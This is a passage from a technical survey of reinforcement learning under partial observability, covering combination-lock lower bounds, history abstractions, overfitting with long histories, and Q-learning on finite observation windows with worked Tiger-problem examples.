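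This helps if a good policy keeps returning to a small part of the tree, but that condition is hard to meet in long problems. With $\gamma = 0.9$, steps after the tenth make up 35% of the discounted time. To reduce $d_{\text{unk}}$ to 5% by learning every history up to a fixed length, an agent would need a length of 28 steps. The Tiger problem has $6 \times 10^{21}$ histories of exactly 28 steps, of which the optimal policy can reach 270 million. Even with $d_{\text{unk}}$ at 5%, the bound on the loss is half of $V_{\max}$.

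The agent also has to find out which part of the tree a good policy visits. Better exploration helps a lot in the Tiger problem, where an agent that always listens hears ten growls on the left about once in ten episodes instead of once in 600,000. In other problems, the agent has no clue which actions to explore.

### The combination lock

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, constructed a family of POMDPs that no algorithm can learn quickly. Each works like a combination lock:

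- An episode has $H$ steps. At each step, the hidden state is either good or bad, and it starts good.
- One secret action per step keeps the state good. Any other action makes it bad for the rest of the episode.
- The observation tells the agent which step it is on, but is the same for the good and bad states.
- The only reward comes at the end. It is 1 with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ if every action was correct, and with probability $1/2$ otherwise. If it isn't 1, it is 0.

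There are $|A|^H$ possible codes, and an episode tests one of them. A code with a single wrong action gives the same rewards as one in which every action is wrong, so the agent can't tell when it is close. The problem is equivalent to choosing between $|A|^H$ slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ from a fair one takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses, and tossing one coin says nothing about the others. Any algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of

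$$\frac{|A|^H}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to find the code reliably, even with unlimited computing power.

Three actions and ten steps give 59,049 possible codes. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the constants in the proof imply that an algorithm limited to 82,000 episodes picks a wrong code at least a third of the time, averaged over the codes.

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) gives the now-common version, in which the correct code always earns 1 and any other code earns 0. Without noise in the reward, the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ disappears, but the number of episodes is still exponential in $H$.

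The lock is simple in most other ways, with only $2H$ hidden states and deterministic transitions. In the ten-step example, the counting formula gives 590 trillion possible sequences of ten observations and ten actions, but only 59,049 are reachable, because the observations are the same in every episode. An agent that knew the code would have one of two beliefs at each step. It wouldn't need memory, since the observation shows which step it is on and therefore which action to take. A problem can therefore have few beliefs and a memoryless optimal policy and still take exponentially long to learn.

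Krishnamurthy and colleagues use the lock to rule out two shortcuts. Restricting the search to policies that use only the latest observation doesn't help, because there is one such policy for each code. Giving the agent a list of candidate value functions that includes the correct one doesn't help either if the list has one candidate per code.

If the agent could see whether the state was good or bad, it could find the code one action at a time. In the noise-free version with three actions and ten steps, it would make at most two mistakes per step and finish within 21 episodes. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) showed that how much exploration Q-learning needs depends on properties of the state space, and that learning a model of the actions can reduce it. In the lock, observations don't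 show what the agent's actions did, so the agent can't learn such a model from them.

The lower bound contains $|A|^H$, whereas the count of histories contains $(|A||\Omega|)^H$. The two differ because the agent chooses its actions but not its observations. Whatever the agent observes, an episode of random actions matches any given deterministic plan with probability $1/|A|^H$, and the same episode can be evidence about many plans. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite an earlier method by Kearns and colleagues that needs on the order of $|A|^H$ samples and depends only weakly on the number of observations.

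Researchers still use variants of the lock. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) describes one with four hidden states per step, in which almost every observation is new to the agent. The agent can't learn the optimal policy for this lock efficiently, even if it can start episodes from intermediate states.

### Assumptions that avoid the exponential bound

The lock is hard because its observations give no information about the hidden state. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a POMDP is weakly revealing. In the simplest version, any two mixtures of hidden states with no state in common must produce different distributions of observations. A number $\alpha$, which is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities, measures how different they are. This singular value is 0 for the lock and $0.85 - 0.15 =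 0.7$ for listening in the Tiger problem. It would be 0.1 if hearing were only 55% accurate.

Their algorithm, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, doesn't store values for histories. It repeats three steps:

1. Keep every POMDP model that explains the data almost as well as the best one does.
2. Among these, find the model with the highest optimal value.
3. Run that model's optimal policy for an episode and add the result to the data.

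If the chosen model is too optimistic, the new data will be evidence against it. A model with fixed dynamics has about $|S|^2|A| + |S||\Omega|$ probabilities, regardless of episode length. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the horizon, $1/\alpha$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

Sometimes the agent needs several observations to distinguish the hidden states. The Tiger problem is an example, because the growl after opening a door is uninformative, but listening afterwards distinguishes the two states. If $m$ successive observations are enough, the guarantee still holds, with an extra factor that is polynomial in $|A|^m$. Some exponential dependence on $m$ is unavoidable, because a short lock can hide the actions that reveal the state. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing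 POMDPs*, narrowed the remaining gap. Leaving out the horizon and logarithmic factors, and assuming many observations, they give these bounds for $m \geq 2$:

| | Number of episodes |
|---|---|
| Enough for the best known algorithms | $\lvert S\rvert^2\,\lvert\Omega\rvert\,\lvert A\rvert^m / (\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Necessary for any algorithm, in the worst case | $(\lvert S\rvert^{3/2} + \lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert)\,\lvert\Omega\rvert^{1/2}\,\lvert A\rvert^{m-1} / (\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

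Both bounds grow with $1/\alpha^2$, so reducing $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 0.1 multiplies them by 49. The necessary number also grows faster with the number of hidden states than in a fully visible MDP, where it is proportional to $|S|$.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, let the learner see the hidden states after the fact during training. In the lock, this would show the agent its first mistake in each episode. Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead assume deterministic transitions, a list of candidate value functions, and optimal action values that depend only on the current observation. The lock violates the last assumption because the same observation has a higher value in the good state than in the bad one.

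Learning from few episodes can still require a great deal of computation. Liu and colleagues' algorithm must search over models and solve a planning problem for each. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) gives an algorithm that avoids this under a similar assumption about the observations. Its running time and number of samples both grow quasi-polynomially, which is slightly faster than polynomial growth.

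Rakhlin and co-authors (2024) study agents that face one of several MDPs, drawn at random at the start of each episode. They show that if the MDPs differ enough, efficient learning is possible at a horizon close to the shortest that allows it.

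## Why learning about one history says little about a similar one

Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem opens the left door, hears a growl on the left, then listens and hears another on the left. A second episode is the same except that the first growl, which carries no information, comes from the right. After either history, the agent is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and any given action has the same value after one history as after the other. But a Q-learning table has separate entries for the two histories and no measure of how similar they are. The agent can try an action 30 times after one history and still have only its initial estimate of that action's value after the other.

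Irrelevant details like this multiply the entries. With two doors and two growls, ten openings in a row can produce any of $4^{10}$, or about a million, histories, all equivalent to a fresh start. If a lamp beside the doors is also on or off at random at each step, the number of ten-step histories rises by a factor of 1,024, from 60 million to 62 billion. The optimal policy ignores the lamp, and the agent can still reach only 21 beliefs in ten steps.

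A table of histories also can't combine the good parts of different runs. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) studied this problem in *Offline RL with Observation Histories*, for agents that learn only from recorded data. Suppose one recorded run takes a good route to a hallway and then gets lost, while another takes a bad route to the same hallway and then finds the goal. If the agent sees the state, the runs share a table entry for the hallway, and Q-learning can join the good start of one to the good ending of the other, which is called trajectory stitching. If the states are histories, the runs share no entries after they first diverge, so Q-learning can't join them at the hallway.

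### Unseen histories and new starting points

An agent may meet an unfamiliar history simply because its training was too short. If the horizon is bounded and the starting distribution stays the same, more episodes eventually solve this. Proposition 3 of Mustakim and Lehnert bounds the loss in the meantime. The simple version assumes optimal actions after every history the agent has seen. The full version also allows for small errors there:

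$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[(1-d_{\text{unk}})\,\varepsilon\Big(R_{\max}+\frac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\Big) + d_{\text{unk}}V_{\max}\Big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected discounted return, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\hat\pi$ is the learned one. As before, $d_{\text{unk}}$ is the discounted share of time in unseen histories. After any history the agent has seen, the action probabilities of $\hat\pi$ differ from those of $\pi^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$.

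With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the largest possible value is 10. If the agent never meets an unseen history and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the bound on the loss is 1.1. If it acts perfectly after the histories it has seen but spends 2% of its time in unseen ones, the bound is 2. At 10% the bound is 10, which every policy satisfies.

The bound has to cover the worst case because it assumes nothing about how the agent acts after histories it hasn't seen. Without a fixed last step, there are infinitely many histories, and an agent can visit only finitely many of them in finite time. Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that an agent can learn to act well after every history only if it uses an abstraction, a function that assigns each history to one of finitely many abstract states.

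More training episodes may not help at all if the starting conditions change after training. Suppose an agent learns the T-maze by starting five steps from the junction, and we then start it 70 steps away. The history "sign, then ten steps east, still in the corridor" has probability zero during training, so no amount of training adds an entry for it.

A change in starting conditions can also make an existing entry wrong. For example, the value of opening the right door after a single growl on the left depends on how likely the tiger is to start on each side. If those odds change, the table's value is wrong, no matter how often the agent has seen this history.

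### Four sources of error

Mustakim and Lehnert's main theorem covers an agent that trains from one distribution of starting states and then acts from another. Averaging the rewards and transitions of all the histories in each abstract state gives a small abstract MDP. The agent solves this MDP for its training starts and uses the resulting policy from the test starts. Its loss there is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big[e_r + \frac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\,e_p + g_r + \frac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\,g_p\Big].$$

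The terms $e_r$ and $e_p$ measure how far the rewards and transition probabilities of individual histories differ from those of their abstract state. The terms $g_r$ and $g_p$ measure how far the abstract MDP for the training starts differs from the one for the test starts. The sum runs over two policies, the optimal policy for the test and the learned policy, and weights each difference by how often it occurs under that policy. Differences that are rare under both policies therefore matter little, which allows much smaller abstractions than a limit on the worst difference would.

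The theorem assumes that the agent has solved the abstract training problem exactly. Allowing for limited training as well, Mustakim and Lehnert distinguish four types of error:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The abstraction merges histories that need different actions | A T-maze agent keeps only its latest observation |
| 2 | Training is too short to learn about every abstract state | A Tiger agent uses full histories, some of which occur once in a billion episodes |
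| 3 | The test leads to abstract states that training rarely or never reached | A T-maze agent uses full histories and starts much further from the junction |
| 4 | The same abstract state has different rewards or transitions in the test | The tiger's starting side has different odds |

If the agent divides histories more finely, it can represent better policies. But it then gets less data for each abstract state, and is more likely to reach states in testing that it never visited in training. If the training and test problems are too different, an agent can fail even with unlimited training.

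### Finding a goal from warm and cold readings

Mustakim and Lehnert tested the effect of history length on a version of the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves up, down, left or right on an infinite grid without seeing its position. After each move, it observes "warm" if it moved closer to the goal and "cold" if not. To reach the goal almost as quickly as possible, it only needs to work out which of eight directions to head in.

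In training, the agent always started within three steps of the goal. Its abstraction kept only the last $k$ actions and observations, which Mustakim and Lehnert call a suffix. For each suffix that could occur from these starts within a fixed horizon, they counted how often each action was optimal across all the positions the agent might be in, and stored the counts in a dictionary.

During the test, the agent looked up its current suffix in the dictionary and chose each action with probability proportional to that action's count. If the suffix wasn't there, it moved at random. The dictionary came from a full enumeration rather than trial and error, so any mistakes could not be due to too little training.

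In the main test, the agent made five walks of up to 500 steps from each point of a diamond around the goal, 50 steps away from it, and Mustakim and Lehnert counted its suboptimal moves. Four-step suffixes gave the best results. With suffixes of one or two steps, the agent made many more mistakes, because these contain too little information about the goal's direction. It also made more mistakes with suffixes longer than four steps, and nearly all the extra ones came after failed lookups. When the dictionary did contain a long suffix, the agent rarely chose badly.

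Long suffixes fail because they carry too much information about the agent's position. An agent that walks straight to the goal from three steps away gets three warm readings, while one that starts 50 steps away can get 50. The right action may be the same in both cases, but a dictionary of long suffixes stores them as unrelated entries.

When the agent started at the distances used in training, its mistakes fell to about two per walk. This is hard to improve on, since the agent needs at least two moves to find out where to go. When it started further away, it made more mistakes, but not in proportion to the distance. The agent could therefore use what it learned near the goal in a much larger task, provided its suffixes were neither too short nor too long.

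### A sign at the start of a chain

Their other experiment resembles the T-maze. The goal is in the middle of a chain of positions. At the start, the agent sees a sign showing whether to go left or right, and after that every position looks the same until the agent reaches the goal. The agent starts close to the goal, on either side, during training, and further away, at varying distances, during testing.

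Mustakim and Lehnert compared two dictionaries. With one that used three abstract states ("saw a left sign", "saw a right sign" and "at the goal"), the agent took the shortest path from every test distance. The other used full histories, and its performance soon fell to that of random movement as the distance grew, because training had produced no histories of five or ten steps.

The three abstract states, like a T-maze summary that omits the agent's position, don't predict when the agent will reach the goal. If the agent starts two steps from the goal and walks straight there, half of its steps end at the goal. If it starts 20 steps away, only one in 20 does. The theorem's bound includes this difference between training and test, although the best action is the same. The bound can therefore be large even when the actual loss is zero.

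An agent with a good abstraction still needs suitable training. If all the starting positions in training had been on one side of the goal, the agent would have seen only one of the two signs and would not have learned how to respond to the other.

### The U-shaped bound and its assumptions

Mustakim and Lehnert also derive a formula for the trade-off. With $n$ abstract states and $T$ training steps, the loss in the test is at most on the order of

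$$\frac{1}{n^{|A|}} + (1-u)\,\varepsilon + u + B, \qquad u = \frac{n-1}{T+n-1}.$$

The first term is the error from merging histories, which falls as the number of abstract states $n$ grows. The fraction $u$ is the expected share of test time spent in abstract states the agent never visited during training, and it rises with $n$. In the states the agent did visit, its estimates are wrong by $\varepsilon$. The constant $B$ covers differences between the training and test MDPs. The falling and rising terms together give a U-shaped curve, so the best $n$ is somewhere in the middle.

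To obtain $u$, Mustakim and Lehnert assume that every possible distribution of visits over the $n$ states is equally likely. The probability $p$ of visiting a particular state then has density $(n-1)(1-p)^{n-2}$. The agent misses this state in $T$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^T$. Averaging over $p$ gives

$$\int_0^1 (n-1)(1-p)^{n-2}(1-p)^T\,dp = \frac{n-1}{T+n-1}.$$

In the warm–cold game, each step has four possible moves and two readings, so there are at most $8^k$ suffixes of $k$ steps. For an agent that learned from 10,000 steps, the formula would give:

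| Steps in the suffix | Possible suffixes | Expected share of test time in unvisited ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 64 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 29% |
| 6 | 262,144 | 96% |

These figures depend on strong assumptions. The formula treats the agent's steps as independent draws, although each step depends on the one before. It also treats the test visits as independent of the training visits, although the test may lead mostly to familiar abstract states or almost entirely to new ones. Finally, it assumes that the estimates for an abstract state are equally accurate whether the agent visited it once or a thousand times.

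The falling side of the curve has a weaker basis than the formula suggests. The lemma that Mustakim and Lehnert cite for it bounds the reward error by $n^{-1/|A|}$, not the formula's $1/n^{|A|}$. With four actions, the formula implies that doubling the number of abstract states divides the error by 16, but halving the lemma's bound takes 16 times as many states. The lemma's bound on the transition error, $n^{-1/(n|A|)}$, rises towards 1 for large $n$, from 0.94 with eight states. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the proof is that performance first improves as the abstraction becomes finer.

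The number of abstract states also isn't enough to predict performance. In the warm–cold game, a one-step suffix has eight possible values and does badly. The eight directions of movement also give eight abstract states, but they are enough to reach the goal in close to the shortest time.

### Bias and overfitting with a fixed set of data

A similar trade-off appears even if the starting conditions stay the same. In *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that has to learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. They split its loss into two parts. Asymptotic bias is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, because the agent's summary of the history leaves something out. Overfitting is the additional loss from limited data.

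Their bound on the bias depends on how much the summary changes the agent's belief. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the largest total difference between the belief given the summary and the belief given the full history. The bias is then at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

For overfitting, suppose the data contain $n$ independent samples of every action after every summary, and let $M$ be the number of possible summaries. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss from overfitting is at most

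$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2M|A|^{1+M}}{\delta}}.$$

The logarithm grows roughly in proportion to $M$, because an agent with $M$ summaries can choose among $|A|^M$ policies. With more policies to choose from, a bad one is more likely to look best by chance.

François-Lavet and colleagues say that both bounds are loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, no policy can lose more than $10R_{\max}$, so the bound on the bias is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005. In the Tiger problem, even beliefs of 0.85 and 0.97 differ by 0.24 on this measure.

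François-Lavet and colleagues therefore also measured the trade-off on 50 randomly generated POMDPs, each with five hidden states, two actions and five observations. The most likely observation in each state had probability 0.5. For each POMDP, they generated datasets of 2 to 5,000 runs, with 100 random actions per run, and repeated this 20 times. The agent estimated an MDP from the data, using the last one, two or three observations and the actions between them as the state. They tested each resulting policy on 1,000 new runs.

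The number of tries per table entry falls quickly as the history gets longer:

| Observations kept | Possible summaries | Average tries of each action per summary, 2 runs | Average tries of each action per summary, 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.2 | 500 |

With only a few runs, keeping one observation gave the highest average return. With more data, the best number rose to two and then to three. With small datasets, the results also depended heavily on luck. In one POMDP, François-Lavet and colleagues generated 50 policies that kept two observations, each from a different dataset of five runs. The worst policy had an expected return of 28, the median 33 and the best 42.

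François-Lavet and colleagues found the same pattern in a more realistic simulation, in which an agent manages a house with solar panels, a battery and hydrogen storage. Every hour, the agent decides whether to make hydrogen, use it or do neither. Recent production and consumption contain information about the season and the weather, which the agent doesn't observe directly. They trained the agent on one year of data, chose its settings using a second and tested it on a third. To simulate having less data, they repeated short blocks within each season, which reduced the variety by a factor of up to 16. Longer histories worked better than shorter ones only when the data was more varied.

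Hong and colleagues later extended this kind of analysis to full histories. For a cautious learning algorithm that is close to optimal in ordinary MDPs, the main term in their bound on the loss is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,|\mathcal{H}|\,H^3}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of possible histories and $H$ is the horizon. The constant $C$ is larger if the data rarely contain what the optimal policy would do. Since $|\mathcal{H}|$ grows exponentially with $H$, so does the amount of data needed to keep the bound small. If the agent learns over a set of summaries instead, their number replaces $|\mathcal{H}|$, at the price of an extra term for the error in the summaries.

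### What changes with a neural network

Few modern agents use tables, however. A neural network calculates its output from features of the history, so it can give similar outputs for similar histories, including ones that never occurred in training. For example, it might learn to ignore the lamp beside the doors. An agent that uses a network also never has to act at random because a lookup failed.

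Mustakim and Lehnert trained no networks, so their experiments don't show that a network would fail with long suffixes. Even a dictionary could probably avoid many of the failures by falling back on a shorter suffix instead of moving randomly. Their conclusion that an agent needs a small, finite set of abstract states depends on treating each state separately. A Tiger agent that counts one side's lead in growls has infinitely many possible counts, but if it learned the rule "open a door once the lead is at least two", it would act correctly at leads it had never seen. They suggest that fewer abstract states may help where larger models don't, but they didn't compare models of different sizes.

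Networks share some of the errors that tables make. If the summary of the history leaves out the sign in a T-maze, no network can recover it. If the odds of the tiger starting on each side change between training and testing, a network will be wrong in the same way as a table.

Evidence also suggests that networks reduce overfitting to long histories without eliminating it. François-Lavet and colleagues repeated their test on random POMDPs using deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a network. The network lost less performance than the table when data were scarce and matched it when data were plentiful, but longer histories still led to more overfitting than shorter ones.

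Networks can sometimes learn to group histories usefully on their own. Hong and colleagues added a training objective that gives two histories similar internal representations if they predict similar rewards and observations. In a maze seen through first-person images, this raised the average reward from 0.43 to 0.58 when the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It made almost no difference in the word game Wordle (−2.19 compared with −2.21), where ordinary training had already given such histories similar representations.

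Robots that learn by imitating people can have more trouble, because their own mistakes lead to histories that no demonstration contains. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that change places in every episode. The robot has to remember how many buttons it has pressed, and it succeeded 56% of the time when given a history of camera images. Mark and colleagues then trained the network to predict the number of presses as well. Its predictions improved on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell to 19%. They conclude that the main problem is that the demonstrations cover only a small share of the possible histories.

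Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, are more optimistic. They trained nearly 200 robot policies with different history lengths, network designs and amounts of data. In one task, the robot pushes a block to the centre of a table and then back to the side it came from, which requires memory. Policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones when trained on 24 demonstrations, but better when trained on 48 or 96. The long-history policies that failed had mostly not learned to push the block properly. When they did complete the pushing, they usually returned the block to the correct side. The results are somewhat uncertain because each policy was trained only once, but they suggest that moderate amounts of data can be enough even though the number of possible histories is enormous.

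Both studies are about imitation learning. A reinforcement learning agent that collects its own data also trains on the histories its mistakes produce, which should make this problem less severe.

Long histories can also cause failures when no entries are missing. *Workspace Models* (2026) warns that irrelevant details in a long history can become shortcuts that predict the right action in training but not afterwards. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that train on a fixed set of video game levels. An agent needs its history to infer what it can't see, but it can also use the history to recognise the level. If only one training level has two enemies before the first platform, an agent that meets two enemies there can follow a memorised route. That route is optimal in training but can fail on a new level that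 begins the same way.

None of this provides a general way to find the right abstraction. Mark and colleagues keep only a few key images, such as those of button presses, but a person has to specify which events matter. Mustakim and Lehnert choose their abstractions by hand and leave learning them to future work. François-Lavet and colleagues recommend choosing the history length by testing on data held back from training, which works if the agent will face similar conditions later. In the warm–cold game, such a test wouldn't reveal the problem with long suffixes, because the dictionary already contains the suffixes that occur near the goal. Lookups fail only when the agent begins further away.

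## Keeping only a recent window of the history

An agent can get a finite set of states by keeping only a window of its last $m$ actions and observations. This is common in deep reinforcement learning, where it is called frame stacking. Updating the window requires no model, and the number of possible windows doesn't grow with time. But two histories with the same window become one state, even if they require different actions.

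### The superstate MDP

To learn a policy over windows, an agent can take these steps:

1. Choose a window length $m$.
2. Act at random in the world. After each step, add the new action and observation to the window and drop the oldest pair.
3. For each window and action, record the average reward and how often each next window followed.
4. Treat these averages as the rewards and transition probabilities of an MDP, and solve it.
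5. From then on, look up the current window and take the action with the highest value.

Q-learning replaces steps 3 and 4 with direct updates to a table of values $Q(w,a)$, where $w$ is a window.

The MDP in step 4 is an estimate of the superstate MDP, whose states are windows. To define it, we fix a prior over the hidden states at the start of the window. Let $b(s \mid w)$ be the belief that results from updating this prior on the contents of $w$ alone. Then

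$$r^m(w,a) = \sum_s b(s \mid w)\,R(s,a), \qquad P^m(w' \mid w,a) = \sum_s\sum_{s'} b(s \mid w)\,T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o),$$

where $w'$ is the window after the agent adds $a$ and $o$ and drops the oldest pair.

The superstate MDP is Markov by definition, but the windows an agent sees in the real problem usually aren't. In the Tiger problem, there are 36 windows of two steps. Suppose the current one is "listen, right, listen, right":

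| What happened just before the window | Probability that the tiger is on the right | Expected reward for opening the left door |
|---|---|---|
| A door opened | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| A door opened, then one listen: left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| A door opened, then one listen: right | 0.995 | +9.4 |

With a prior of 0.5, the superstate MDP uses +6.7 in all three cases. Its solution is to open a door whenever the last two growls agree, which is sometimes a mistake. A longer window makes such mistakes rarer:

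| Steps in the window | Rule | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always listen | −1 |
| 2 | Open when two listens in a row agree | 0.67 |
| 3 | Open when the first two listens after an opening agree, or when any three in a row agree | 1.05 |
| All | Open when one side is two growls ahead | 1.08 |

A three-step window therefore gets most of the benefit of full memory here, and there are 216 possible windows of that length. Each further step multiplies that number by six.

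### What Q-learning on windows converges to

The usual convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't apply to windows, because it requires a Markov state. Sinha and Mahajan present a theorem that covers any finite agent state $z$, including a window. It makes three assumptions:

- The agent follows a fixed behaviour policy $\mu$ while it learns, and $\mu$ chooses actions from $z$, possibly at random.
- Under $\mu$, the hidden state, observation, agent state and action together form a Markov chain that can get from any of its values to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. The agent tries every action in every agent state infinitely often.
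- The learning rates meet the same two conditions as in ordinary Q-learning.

The table then converges with probability 1. Let $\zeta^\mu(s \mid z,a)$ be the long-run share of time that the hidden state is $s$, among the times when the agent takes $a$ in $z$. The limit is the solution of

$$Q^\mu(z,a) = \sum_s \zeta^\mu(s \mid z,a)\,R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{z'} P^\mu(z' \mid z,a)\max_{a'} Q^\mu(z',a'),$$

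where $P^\mu$ averages the transition probabilities with the same weights. This is the optimality equation of an MDP, but both its rewards and its transitions depend on $\mu$.

If the agent chooses its actions at random, regardless of the growls, the tiger is on the right in 97% of the cases where the agent opens the left door after two growls on the right, and the average immediate reward in these cases is +6.7. If the agent instead nearly always follows the rule learned from this data, which is to open a door when two growls agree, it rarely hears three growls in a row on the same side, so the most reliable cases mostly disappear. The tiger is then on the right in only 95% of the remaining cases and the average reward is +4.8, so tables learned from the two sets of data converge to different values.

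This can't happen with an information state, because all the histories that share one have the same expected rewards and transition probabilities. The behaviour policy changes how often each history occurs, but the weights don't affect an average of equal numbers. The limit is therefore $Q^*$ for any behaviour policy that keeps trying every action. For other agent states, Sinha and Mahajan bound the loss by treating $z$ as an approximate information state.

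Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, proved that Q-learning converges for windows in particular. They also showed that when the agent explores by choosing actions at random, independently of everything else, the limit is the solution of the superstate MDP whose prior is the long-run distribution of the hidden state during exploration. The agent never has to calculate this distribution.

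Their proof requires a learning rate of $1/k$ at the $k$th visit to an entry, so that every visit counts equally. To show why the rate matters, they describe a hidden state that alternates between two values. If the learning rate is zero on every second step, the agent learns from only one of the two values, and which one depends on the starting state. Sinha and Mahajan's theorem excludes this example by ruling out periodic chains.

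A learning rate of $1/k$ can make learning very slow. Kara and Yüksel cite a bound on the number of samples that grows like $(|\Omega||A|)^{m/(1-\gamma)}$. With six action–observation pairs, as in the Tiger problem, and $\gamma = 0.9$, each extra step in the window multiplies this bound by $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. Kara and Yüksel note that other learning rates can be faster.

### Two problems in which the best fixed rule falls short

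Q-learning on windows produces a fixed deterministic rule, which always takes the same action in the same agent state. An MDP always has an optimal rule of this kind, but when the agent state is not an information state, a rule that changes over time or one that randomises can be better. Sinha and Mahajan give an example of each, with only the latest observation as the agent state.

In the first example, the hidden states are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent starts in state 1. Each state has one correct action, which gives a reward of +1 and moves the agent to the next state. The other action gives a reward of −1 and sends the agent back to state 1. Action 0 is correct in states 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with gaps that grow by one each time, and action 1 is correct in all other states.

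An agent with a clock can ignore its observations and take the actions

$$1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, \dots$$

It earns +1 at every step, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

Without a clock, there are only four deterministic rules, because the observation takes two values. The best of them is worth

$$\frac{1+\gamma-\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^3} = \frac{1.09}{0.271} \approx 4.02.$$

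This is the value of earning +1, +1 and −1 in an endless cycle. Sinha and Mahajan found by simulation that randomising adds almost nothing here.

The second example is the three-state world without observations, in which the best fixed rule takes action 1 with probability about 0.39. Action 1 always earns −0.5, so choosing it at every step is worth −5 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Action 0 earns −1, 0 or 2, depending on the hidden state. If the agent chooses action 1 with probability $p$ at every step, both its rewards and its transitions are mixtures of those for the two actions:

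$$r_p = (1-p)\,r_0 + p\,r_1, \qquad P_p = (1-p)\,P_0 + p\,P_1.$$

The value from the starting state is the corresponding entry of $(I - \gamma P_p)^{-1} r_p$. Although $r_p$ and $P_p$ are linear in $p$, the inverse isn't, so the best $p$ can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Randomising helps here only because the rule can't change over time. Sinha and Mahajan prove this by imagining a designer who chooses a whole sequence of rules before the agent starts. The designer sees nothing during the run, but can calculate the joint probability distribution of the hidden state and the agent state at each step. The current distribution and the chosen rule determine the next distribution, so the distribution can serve as the state of an MDP whose actions are rules. The designer's value is a convex function of the rule, so it reaches its maximum over the set of randomised rules at a corner, which is a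 deterministic rule. Some time-varying deterministic policy is therefore at least as good as any randomised one.

These results suggest using actor–critic methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions and so can learn a randomised rule. The learner could also use a different rule at each step of a fixed-length cycle, since the convergence theorem extends to such periodic policies.

### Filter stability and the length of the window

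Dropping old observations is harmless if they no longer affect the belief. Filter stability means that if two agents start with different priors but take the same actions and receive the same observations, their beliefs converge. The same applies to two histories that end in the same window, because they differ only in the belief at the start of the window. If the window is long enough for the beliefs to be close by its end, the two histories have similar expected rewards and similar probabilities for the next observation, and therefore similar values.

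The beliefs can move further apart on some steps. For example, if the two beliefs that the tiger is on the left are 0.97 and 0.85, a growl from the right lowers them to 0.85 and 0.5, and the difference grows from 0.12 to 0.35. But if 0.97 is the correct belief, this growl has a probability of only 0.17. A growl from the left reduces the difference to 0.02, so on average the difference falls to 0.08.

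Kara and Yüksel measure this average. Let $L_t$ be the largest expected difference, over all policies, between the true belief at the end of a window that starts at time $t$ and the belief calculated from the window alone. The difference here is the sum of the absolute differences over all hidden states, so it is at most 2. If no step costs more than $C$, the learned policy's expected extra cost compared with the optimal policy is at most

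$$\frac{2C}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t L_t.$$

They bound $L_t$ with the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how much the outcomes of different states overlap. In one of their machine-repair examples, a broken machine that nobody repairs stays broken at the next step with probability 0.9, and a working machine breaks with probability 0.4. The two distributions share $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$ of their probability. The overlap is also 0.5 when someone is repairing the machine, so the coefficient for transitions is $\delta_T = 0.5$. The sensor is right 70% of the time in either state, so the coefficient for observations is $\delta_O = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$.

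At each step, the expected difference between two beliefs shrinks at least by the factor

$$\lambda = (1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_O),$$

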